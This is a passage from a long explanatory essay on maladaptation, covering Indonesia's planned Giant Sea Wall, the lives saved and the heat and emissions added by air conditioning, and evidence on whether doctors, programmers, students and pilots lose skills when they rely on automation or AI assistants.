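Jakarta's officials have also had political reasons to prefer engineering. *The evolution of Jakarta's flood policy over the past 400 years* attributes the persistence of engineered defences partly to the quick relief they give after a major flood, which suits short political cycles. However, the defences themselves can be slow to build. Jevoncia analysed 130 documents and interviewed five people with a stake in Jakarta's earlier US$40 billion coastal defence plan, and found only partial progress on a first phase that was due in 2016. The government still planned to expand the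 project dramatically.

### Java's Giant Sea Wall in late 2026

The plan now covers most of Java's north coast. President Prabowo Subianto said on 3 December 2026 that Indonesia would build a 575-kilometre seawall for US$100 billion over 15 to 20 years (Waluyo 2026, *Prabowo Ungkap Proyek Giant Sea Wall di Pantura*). In May, the expected cost had been at least US$80 billion, and construction was due to start in September (Goebel, Roitman and Dewi 2026, *The Giant Sea Wall project*).

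The start has since slipped to 2027. The authority in charge has divided the wall into 15 segments and plans to begin with about 43 kilometres in Jakarta Bay and 70 kilometres in Semarang Bay (Sigit, 2026, *Proyek Giant Sea Wall Dimulai 2027, Dua Lokasi Awal Jadi Prioritas*). Jakarta's governor expects work in Jakarta Bay to start in March 2027 (Nugraha, 2026, *Proyek Giant Sea Wall Teluk Jakarta Direncanakan Mulai Maret 2027*).

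The government argues that the wall is needed because people are already in danger. Officials say it will protect 50 to 55 million people from sinking land and tidal floods. Antara News' *Giant sea wall to protect about 55 million people* (2026) reports that they made this case in October at Timbulsloko, a village in Central Java where water has left only the roofs of some homes and schools showing. At Semarang's airport, water has reached the end of the runway. The levee effect is a remote worry for people in such places, because they need protection now and did not move there because of a wall.

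The planning minister has also warned of losses between Rp544 trillion (about US$33 billion) and more than Rp2 quadrillion by 2029 if Indonesia does not adapt, according to RRI's *Indonesia Links Sea-Level Rise Risk Assessment to Giant Sea Wall Plans* (2026). This is a stronger argument for adaptation in general than for this wall, because the estimate seems to cover climate risk across the whole country and a wall that takes 15 years or more to build can prevent few losses by 2029.

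Many critics object that the wall does nothing about the sinking. Jevoncia gives an average rate of 7.5 centimetres a year for Jakarta, which would lower the ground by 1.5 metres in the 20 years the wall might take. By comparison, Balboni and Hsiao cite a projected rise in global sea level of 0.4 to 0.69 metres by 2100 under 2°C of warming. Groundwater pumping is a major cause of the sinking. Stratsea's *concrete against collapse* (2026) describes a cycle in which too few homes and factories have piped water, so the rest draw on wells, the land sinks and the floods get worse. Indonesia can slow the sinking by supplying piped water and enforcing its limits on wells. The government includes tighter groundwater controls in its short-term strategy, but its record of enforcement has been weak.

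The wall could also do direct damage. An expert at Gadjah Mada University warns in UGM's *north java sea wall project raises concerns over coastal ecosystems* that heavy structures can press down soft ground and shift erosion to other parts of the coast. Fishers with small boats, who can work only one to three miles from the shore, describe their worries about the wall in Republika's *Suara Cemas Nelayan Pantura terhadap Proyek Tanggul Laut Raksasa* (2026). In three villages in Kendal, on the same coast, Goebel and colleagues found that raised roads and flood walls moved harm from one household to another by channelling water into low-lying homes nearby. Grants helped some families raise their floors and roofs, but poorer families sometimes turned the money down because they could not afford their share of the cost.

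Goebel and colleagues still think the wall could be useful if the government controls groundwater use, cleans up the rivers and designs the works with local communities. The American experience suggests also limiting new building behind the wall. A critic quoted by APSN (2025) called for a similar limit, a halt to converting coastal land into industrial zones, tourist areas and ports. In the same exchange, the responsible minister accepted that some stretches of coast need only stronger embankments. The current design includes mangroves as well as concrete.

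Other parts of the design could increase or reduce the danger. The plans for Jakarta Bay include a toll road, a railway, a gas pipeline and power cables, which would probably make the land behind the wall more attractive to developers. They also include a reservoir of about 7,000 hectares, which could supply some of the water that people now pump from the ground. The outcome depends largely on whether piped water reaches homes and factories before the new estates are built.

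Little of this is irreversible yet. The authority's 2027 budget for early work is Rp481.1 billion (about US$26 million), less than a thirtieth of one percent of the planned cost, so the government could still shorten, redesign or drop the wall. The promise to defend the coast may be harder to take back, because developers who rely on it can start building long before the wall exists.

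## Air conditioning that saves lives and adds heat

An air conditioner makes the air outside a little hotter because it moves heat from a room to the outdoors and releases heat from the electricity it uses. If that electricity comes from coal or gas, the air conditioner also adds to global warming. Some European critics call air conditioning maladaptation for these reasons, but it has also prevented a great many deaths.

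### Fewer deaths on hot days

The most detailed historical evidence comes from the United States, where Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2016), in *Adapting to Climate Change*, matched each state's monthly death counts with daily temperatures from 1900 to 2004. In effect, they compared unusually hot Julys in Illinois with ordinary ones, after allowing for anything that affected the whole country in the same month. Between 1931 and 1959, one extra day averaging above 90°F (32°C) raised a state's monthly death rate by about 2.2%. Between 1960 and 2004, it raised the rate by 0.34%. For all days averaging above 80°F (27°C), the effect on deaths fell by about 75% over the century. Barreca and colleagues estimated that this meant about 20,000 fewer deaths a year than if hot days had stayed as deadly as they were before 1960.

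They tested three possible causes: electricity in the home, access to doctors, and home air conditioning, which spread from 12% of households in 1960 to 87% in 2004. Only air conditioning had a clear effect. They estimate that going from no air conditioning to air conditioning in every home removes 2.1 percentage points of the effect of a day above 90°F, nearly all of it.

Air conditioners weren't distributed at random, though, so if families bought fans in the same years, the estimate would include lives that fans had saved. Barreca and colleagues therefore checked deaths that air conditioning shouldn't affect, and found that it made no difference to deaths on cooler days or in car accidents. It made the most difference for people over 65 and for Black Americans, who were more vulnerable to heat. But on milder days, between 80 and 89°F, much of the improvement seems to have come before air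 conditioning was common, so air conditioning probably doesn't explain all of it.

Other studies differ on how much air conditioning has reduced deaths from heat. *Heat-related mortality and adaptation to heat in the United States* covers 105 cities from 1987 to 2005. Deaths associated with a 10°F rise in temperature fell from 51 to 19 per 1,000 deaths over that period, but the study found no statistically significant evidence that central air conditioning was the reason. More than half of American homes already had some air conditioning by 1980, so central systems may have added less protection. By contrast, Heutel, Miller and Molitor (2017) studied elderly Americans from 1992 to 2011 and found that air conditioning explained nearly all the regional differences in deaths from heat.

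A newer study by Kai Chen of Yale and colleagues estimates that home air conditioning prevents fewer deaths, 5,267 a year, but still cuts heat deaths by more than half, according to the press release in Nature Asia's *Health* (2026). The team compared nearly 30 million American deaths between 2010 and 2020 with the electricity that households in each county used for cooling. They had cooling data only for 2015 and applied it to the whole period. The figure of 20,000 is higher partly because it is based on a comparison of today's risk with the risk before 1960.

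The researchers also found that the benefit levelled off above the median level of use. Some people who own an air conditioner use it much less than that. Narasimha Rao, a co-author, told Peseckyte that some poorer households bear the heat to save money for food (*Air conditioners save thousands of lives every year in the US*, 2026).

### Emissions from electricity and refrigerants

The United Nations expects annual greenhouse gas emissions from air conditioning to rise from 4.5 billion to 7.2 billion tons over the next 25 years or so, according to KLKN-TV's *Keeping cool saves thousands of lives yearly*. The higher figure is almost as much as the United States and Europe now emit together. Barnett and O'Neill objected to Melbourne's desalination plant partly because it, too, would increase emissions. In *Adapting to Climate Change*, an early draft of their study, Barreca, Clay and colleagues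 (2013) wrote that air conditioning appears to be the most promising technology for protecting poor countries from heat, but that its spread would speed up climate change.

Most of these emissions come from generating electricity, so they depend heavily on how a country makes its power. The rest come from refrigerants, the fluids that carry heat through the machine. Many are hydrofluorocarbons, which trap a lot of heat if they leak. Outlook India's *Is Air Conditioning Becoming Europe's New Climate War?* explains that regulators are pushing manufacturers towards propane and carbon dioxide, which do far less damage, although propane is flammable and needs new safety standards in blocks of flats.

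Some of the emissions come from cooling that protects nobody. Chen told the Associated Press (in a story carried by KLKN-TV) that more than half of the cases the team examined could count as overuse, and that many places treat 24°C as a reasonable limit. Reducing very heavy use would therefore lower emissions with few or no extra deaths.

### Waste heat in the street

Air conditioners release heat into the city, where people without air conditioning have to live with it. De Munck, Pigeon and colleagues (2013), in *How much can air conditioning increase air temperatures*, simulated this effect in Paris during six days of the deadly heat wave of August 2003. The city's existing cooling systems made the streets about 0.5°C warmer than they would have been with no air conditioning. Some of those systems release heat by evaporating water, and others release it into the Seine. With ordinary dry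 units in their place, the increase was 1°C, and doubling the heat from dry units raised it to 2°C.

The effect was greatest at night, even though air conditioners release more heat by day, because the layer of air that mixes above the city is shallower then. The same amount of heat therefore warms a smaller volume of air by more. Researchers at Arizona State University found the same pattern in a simulation of Phoenix, where waste heat barely changed daytime temperatures near the ground but raised night temperatures by more than 1°C in some places.

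This timing is harmful to people who sleep with the windows open. Barreca and colleagues found that before 1960, a day when the temperature never fell below 80°F (27°C) raised the monthly death rate about four times as much as an afternoon above 100°F (38°C).

Higher figures for Paris usually assume far more air conditioning. According to Euronews (2023), a French politician's claim that air conditioning could add up to 2°C came from a 2020 study that assumed every building in a city like Paris was cooled to 23°C. The type of system also matters. Tremeac, Bousquet and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Influence of air conditioning management on heat island in Paris* that the best choice was to send the heat into water or the ground. That requires shared pipes or drilling, which a tenant buying a portable unit during a heat wave can't arrange.

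### How strong the feedback is

Hotter streets make air conditioners work harder, which heats the streets further. Alex Mahalov, who worked on the Phoenix study, called this a "vicious feedback loop" in Fronteras Desk's *Air Conditioners Heat Up Metro Phoenix Nights*.

Suppose each unit of cooling creates a need for a further fraction g of a unit. (This g is unrelated to the one in the levee example.) The extra cooling also releases heat, which creates a need for g² more, and so on. Total demand is then

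1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

times the original, as long as g is below 1. If g is 0.05, the feedback adds about 5%. If g is 0.5, demand doubles, and if g is 0.9, it rises tenfold. Demand grows without limit only as g approaches 1.

Comparing the warming from waste heat with the gap between outdoor and indoor temperatures gives a rough value of g for Phoenix. In a severe heat wave, outdoor temperatures range from 32 to 45°C. If people keep their homes at 24°C, the average gap is about 14.5°C. If cooling demand is proportional to that gap and waste heat accounts for 1°C of it, g is about 0.07. Waste heat adds little warmth by day, so half that value is more realistic. The feedback then adds between 3% and 8% to Phoenix's demand for cooling.

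In a milder city, g can be higher because the gap is smaller. Suppose Paris averages 31°C in a heat wave and people cool their rooms to 26°C, the setting de Munck and colleagues used. In their most extreme scenario, waste heat widens the gap from 5 to 7°C, so g is about 0.29 and demand rises by 40%. Both figures are probably too high, because the 2°C increase doesn't last all day and much of the heat in a room comes from sunshine, people and appliances, regardless of the outdoor temperature.

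Air conditioning also creates a slower feedback loop through the global climate. If its emissions rise steadily along the UN's projected path, they will total roughly 150 billion tonnes over 25 years. By the IPCC's central estimate, a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C, so those emissions would add about 0.07°C. That would widen the gap in Phoenix by about half a percent. The warming accumulates for as long as generating the power emits carbon dioxide, but over a few decades this loop is weaker than the one in the street.

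For air conditioning, g therefore seems to be about 0.05 in a very hot city and perhaps a few times higher in a dense, mild one that relies on dry units. Neither value is close to producing runaway feedback. However, g measures only how much extra cooling people need, so it omits the harm to a neighbour who has no air conditioner and whose bedroom is a degree warmer because of everyone else's.

### A blackout during a heat wave

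Air conditioning also stops when the power fails. Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023), in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, simulated this for Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix. They took a severe five-day heat wave from each city's records for 1980–2009 and modelled the temperature outdoors and inside different kinds of home. They gave the homes simulated residents, with daily routines based on a survey of how Americans spend their time. In the blackout version, every home loses power for 48 hours, and power returns over the next 72 hours, starting with the homes nearest to substations.

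| City | Homes with central air conditioning | Deaths with power | Deaths with blackout | Emergency visits with power | Emergency visits with blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 94% | 2 | 6 | 76 | about 12,540 |
| Detroit | 53% | 107 | 221 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Phoenix | 99% | 19 | about 13,250 | 260 | about 816,570 |

The Phoenix figures imply that almost 1% of the city's residents would die within five days and more than half would need emergency care. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that their model keeps all residents at home, although many would drive somewhere cooler, and that it omits evacuations and emergency cooling centres. But Phoenix has fewer than 3,000 emergency beds, so overwhelmed hospitals could raise the death toll further.

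A more serious problem is how the model estimates deaths from heat. The published statistics relate deaths to outdoor temperature, so Stone and colleagues had to convert the heat each resident experienced into an equivalent outdoor temperature. In a city where nearly everyone has air conditioning, a hotter day outside barely changes what people experience. The conversion therefore turns a modest rise indoors into a very large one outdoors. The blackout raises the average temperature that Phoenix residents experience from 26.3 to 32.7°C, which is dangerous for many old people but not unheard of.

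At typical American death rates, roughly 150 people would die in a city of Phoenix's size in an ordinary five days, so 13,250 extra deaths means a risk of death about 90 times higher. In the statistics that Stone and colleagues used for Phoenix, each extra degree raises the risk by about 5.5%. If they applied that rate throughout, some residents must have had an equivalent outdoor temperature above 100°C, for which no data on deaths exist. The results for Atlanta are also odd, because the same blackout triples deaths there but multiplies emergency visits by 165.

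Stone and colleagues compare the estimate with recorded deaths. In 2021, officials in the Phoenix area recorded 130 heat deaths among about 8,200 homeless people, or 1.6%. As Stone and colleagues point out, those deaths occurred over a whole warm season, so they are weak evidence of how many people with houses would die in five days. A long blackout in a Phoenix heat wave would very likely kill many people, but 13,250 is a poor guide to how many.

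### Worsening a hazard and depending on a protection

Air conditioners make the heat worse through their waste heat and emissions while they run, and people who depend on them are harmed when they stop. Clean electricity would cut Phoenix's emissions but leave the city just as reliant on the grid. A diesel generator would reduce that reliance but increase emissions.

Stone and colleagues suggest that widespread air conditioning may increase vulnerability when the grid fails. It can leave people worse off than if they had never had it, but only if people have changed something else because of it. Without air conditioning, the same people in the same houses would face blackout conditions in every heat wave, so losing it for a few days can't by itself make them worse off. But air conditioning may have encouraged people to move to the desert, or builders to leave out shade and cross-ventilation.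 A blackout would then harm people who might otherwise have lived somewhere cooler or in a better house, which would be a version of the levee effect.

The comparison also changes if the alternative is air conditioning with a fallback for blackouts. In the simulated blackout, highly reflective roofs cut deaths by 66% in Phoenix and by more than 20% in the other two cities. Shading half of every street with trees cut deaths by 27% in Phoenix and by 14–19% in the other two. These percentages come from the same model and should be treated with the same caution, but roofs and trees work without electricity. A city that relied on air conditioning without them would be more vulnerable than necessary.

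The two kinds of harm can also combine, because cooling strains the grid it relies on. Cooling sometimes uses half of the Phoenix region's electricity (Pearson, 2014). Stone and colleagues report that major American blackouts rose by 151% between 2015–16 and 2020–21, and that most happened in summer, though storms and wildfires caused some of the summer ones.

### Europe's dispute

About 20% of European homes have air conditioning, compared with 90% in the United States (CBS News, *Is Europe embracing air conditioning as deadly heat waves become more common?*, 2026). The gap became a political issue in France during a summer 2025 heat wave, when the far-right leader Marine Le Pen called for a "major air-conditioning equipment plan". The ecology minister called air conditioning an "inadequate adaptation" (Goury-Laffont, *French government pours cold water on Le Pen's air conditioning push*,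 2025). The left and President Macron's allies preferred insulation and greenery, with air conditioning as a back-up (The Local, *French politicians embroiled in fiery debate over air conditioning*, 2025).

The argument intensified in June 2026, when France had another record heat wave. More than 1,400 people died on each of two days, compared with 900 to 1,000 a day in spring, according to public health figures a deputy quoted in the Assemblée nationale's *Adaptation thermique des logements*, a record of parliamentary questions. Le Pen's party proposed spending €20 billion on public buildings, including large-scale air conditioning. In the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du 6 juillet 2026* (2026), the Green deputy Marie-Charlotte Garin blamed heat deaths on greenhouse gas emissions and on the government's failure to protect people.

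Opponents of mass air conditioning worry mainly that it would displace other measures. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Heatwaves* warns that it could lock households into high-emission habits and distract from systemic solutions. Economists at DG Trésor, the French treasury, consider a massive short-term roll-out unsustainable, although France's official energy plans allow for a measured one. A text from the Université populaire de Toulouse calls air conditioning maladaptation and argues that running it on electricity changes little if use rises sharply, because low-carbon power also damages the environment.

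The opposing argument is that withholding cooling does more harm. An average of 60,000 Europeans a year died from heat between 2022 and 2024, and people with air conditioning are roughly a quarter as likely to die from it, according to EconoFact's *Fact Check* (2026). If a fifth of Europeans have air conditioning now and everyone else gained the same protection, deaths would fall to about 18,000 a year. This estimate is optimistic, because people who own air conditioners are probably already richer and healthier, and some new owners could not afford to run them. But half that reduction would still save about 21,000 lives a year.

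Older ways of keeping cool are also becoming less effective. Parisians used to open their shutters and windows at night and close them in the morning to trap the cool air. Carbon Brief's *Eight facts about air conditioning amid an overheated global debate* quotes Richard Black of Climate Analytics, who thinks this kind of adaptation has reached its limit.

Running air conditioning on clean power removes much of the objection about emissions. The French deputy Alexandre Allegret-Pilot complained that the energy market had paid solar producers to disconnect their panels in the middle of the heat wave, according to the Assemblée nationale. Using that electricity for cooling would have added almost no emissions. Barnett and O'Neill objected to running Melbourne's plant on renewables because the same power could have replaced coal elsewhere, but that objection doesn't apply to electricity nobody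 was using. Solar surpluses end at sunset, however, so cooling on hot nights needs stored or other low-carbon power. Clean power also doesn't stop refrigerants from leaking or air conditioners from heating the streets.

Euronews' *Neither pro nor con* (2026) reported that the European Commission took no side on air conditioning in June 2026. By September, Peseckyte described its approach as prioritising cooler buildings and cities and using efficient air conditioning where people need it. This is a sensible long-term plan, but insulating and shading a continent's buildings will take decades, and many old people in top-floor flats and care homes need cooling next summer. They can have air conditioning while work on the buildings continues. A flat with shutters, a reflective roof and a small air conditioner uses less power on an ordinary hot day than one with air conditioning alone, and it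 stays bearable for longer if the power fails.

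## Doctors, programmers and pilots whose skills fade under automation

People who hand a task to a machine may slowly lose the ability to do it, or never learn it, and both are forms of deskilling. A household can fall back on shutters and a reflective roof in a blackout, but for much of the work that people now give to AI, the only fallback is somebody who can still do it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes "enfeeblement", a growing dependence on AI for mental work that people used to do themselves, among the ways AI could gradually undermine human agency. Direct evidence of deskilling is still thin and comes mainly from colonoscopy clinics and short experiments on learning. Airline pilots provide a much longer record of work under older kinds of automation.

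### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software analyses the video live and marks anything that looks like a growth.

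Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors' unaided work changed after they started using this software. Four Polish centres, in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski, had installed it in late 2021 for a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when people were still getting used to it.

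Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. If AI caused the whole drop, they were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would once have found some. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

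The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Workload was one such change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

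Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely altered the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The drop was largest at the two centres with the highest initial detection rates, as one would expect if their autumn rates had been high by chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

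The results from days with the software on are also puzzling. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than the 22.4% on days without it but fewer than the 28.4% before they had any AI. If AI helps and only unaided skill had faded, detection with AI should have been higher than the original rate. Either the doctors had become so much less attentive that the software could not make up for it, or something else was lowering detection on all days. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% is also small enough to be due to chance.

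Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI assistance become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. That seems more likely than the doctors forgetting how to find adenomas, because they were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies unaided, and three months is a short time after a career of nearly three decades. A lapse of attention would be just as bad for the patient, but it should be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

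### Detection with AI on, and after its removal

In most trials, AI helps while it is running. A review titled *Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants, in which AI raised the detection rate by a relative 20%. Budzyń and colleagues point out that such trials will make AI look better than it is if doctors in the comparison group also use AI on other days and this makes their unaided work worse.

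An American study largely avoids this problem because it assigned whole facilities. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, gave detection software to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 that did not get it. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Doctors with high initial rates improved about as much as those with low ones. This is good evidence that AI improves on ordinary colonoscopy, not just on colonoscopy by doctors whom AI has made careless. The study did not test how well the doctors performed once the software was off. The agency has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, so it will soon have none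 without AI to use for comparison.

A German trial with experienced examiners in private practice, however, found no significant gain in adenoma detection with AI (ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial*, 2026). An international trial at expert centres also found none in patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer (GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*). Many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces cancers or deaths.

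The best test of whether skill survives automation comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers removed it. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because such polyps can be recorded without the laboratory test needed to confirm adenomas, which makes them quicker to record.

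| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, while the Norwegian confidence intervals rule out a fall of more than 24% for the experienced doctors and 21% for the inexperienced ones. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but an effect as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one would fit both studies.

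Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two. The Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using AI, so the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. A less reassuring explanation is that AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The beginners' first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. Beginners would normally improve in that time, so an unchanged score could mean that they missed some learning. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

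Two other studies are mildly encouraging. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists over three years, and *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that those with high detection rates kept improving in their unaided work, while those with low rates stayed about the same. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six people. For now, lasting deskilling among endoscopists is possible but unproven.

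### Programmers learning a new library

A beginner who relies on AI may never acquire the skills that an experienced endoscopist could lose. The evidence on beginners is better, because researchers can assign learners at random.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could ask an AI assistant, GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

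The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin report a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27. The AI group learned less and saved about two minutes, though the time difference could easily be due to chance. Some people spent so long composing questions for the AI that they lost the time they would have saved on writing code.

The largest gap was in debugging, the work of finding out why a program fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more practice at it. The median programmer in that group ran into three errors and had to fix them, compared with one in the AI group. Debugging is also one of the skills people need to check code that AI has written.

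How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants had it write everything. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Another four kept asking it to find and fix their errors. They took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as the group without AI. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or keener to learn.

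The experiment lasted about an hour, with the quiz straight after the task, so it did not measure what happens over a year at work. Participants received a flat fee and did not need to know Trio afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents that do the whole job, since these require even less effort from the person. In their early pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, which suggests that it is hard to hold back. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings to stop it.

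### School mathematics and the design of the tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. During four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, one group practised with only their textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same underlying model but had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton).

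| Group | Practice with AI | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better than textbook group | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | about the same |

Many pupils with GPT Base asked for the solution and copied it. They did not think they had learned any less, which makes this habit hard for them to correct on their own. Pupils with GPT Tutor more often tried the problem themselves or asked for help with it.

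A tutor that gives hints can therefore prevent most of the harm. But pupils who used GPT Tutor did no better than the textbook group in the exam, even though they had done more than twice as well in practice. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have overestimated how much the tutor helped them learn.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss among American adults after 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. Participants worked through a series of fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone.

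However, that comparison was unfair because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying. They fixed this in a second experiment by testing people before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank to about a third of its earlier size, 71% against 77%, but was still statistically significant. People who had used AI also skipped more problems in both experiments, although the difference in the second could have been chance.

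The loss was again concentrated among people who asked the assistant for answers. The 61% who said they had mainly done so solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People who were offered the assistant but didn't use it solved 89%, far more than the control group. Since the control group had also worked without AI, avoiding it can't explain that difference. People who choose not to use an assistant are probably better at fractions or enjoy them more, and the same differences may explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

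AI can also improve learning. In a supervised experiment, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, some with ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it straight afterwards, and they kept their lead a week later. By then their unaided essays had also improved in style and relevance, especially among students who had used AI to explain ideas. Students who had AI produce text wrote better essays at the time but lost the gain when they wrote alone.

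The experiments differ in subject and length, but they mostly agree that people learn less when AI does the part of the task they were supposed to practise. Whether this adds up over years is unknown. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website where nobody enforces limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao then checked which of them appeared in two international contests that have qualifying rounds, in-person supervision and a ban on AI. The patterns suggest that people who use AI alongside their own practice can still get into these contests, while those who use it instead of practising do not, even though both groups can submit equally good work on the website.

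Employers have the same difficulty. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI adoption reveal far more about how people use skills they already have than about whether newcomers are acquiring them. A firm could look more productive every year while its junior staff learned less and less, and discover this only when its senior staff retired.

### What airline pilots forget

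On a normal airline flight, the autopilot does most of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that hand-flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

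Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks. This fits the idea, which Budzyń and colleagues proposed for endoscopists, that automation weakens attention before technique. But the study tested only 16 pilots in a simulator, and the association does not prove that mind-wandering caused the errors.

The best-known accident of this kind is the crash of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed. The aircraft was still flyable, and the readings came back within about a minute. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled. It fell into the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board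 died.

The French accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in their 2012 final report that the crew had not connected the loss of airspeed readings with the correct procedure and had never recognised the stall. They also criticised the information available to the crew. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and restarted when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct response seemed to trigger it.

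The BEA found that neither co-pilot had ever trained in hand-flying at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there, so they had no such skills to forget. The airline and its regulators had relied on automation to make this training unnecessary, or had at least not noticed that it was needed. People often cite the accident as proof that automation makes pilots forget how to fly, but these findings support a narrower claim. The co-pilots were more like the programmers who never learned to debug than like the Polish endoscopists.

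Regulators responded by requiring practice. Since March 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand at low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and on instrument departures and arrivals. Pilots must also practise recovering from a full stall and from dangerous pitch or bank angles. European rules require similar training in preventing and recovering from a loss of control. Regulators mostly encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights rather than require it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots do it when conditions are suitable, but set no minimum amount.

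The exercise with unreliable airspeed seems well chosen, because the pilot has to work out what has failed as well as keep the aircraft level. If Casner and colleagues are right, hours of holding a heading by hand would mostly maintain the skill that lasts longest anyway.

Flying has meanwhile become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Automation does not account for all of the gain, since engines, weather forecasting, collision warnings and training also improved. Still, these figures already include any deaths caused by faded skills, so deskilling has killed far fewer people than all these changes together have saved. Flying might be safer still if pilots had practised more.

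### When a lost skill does harm

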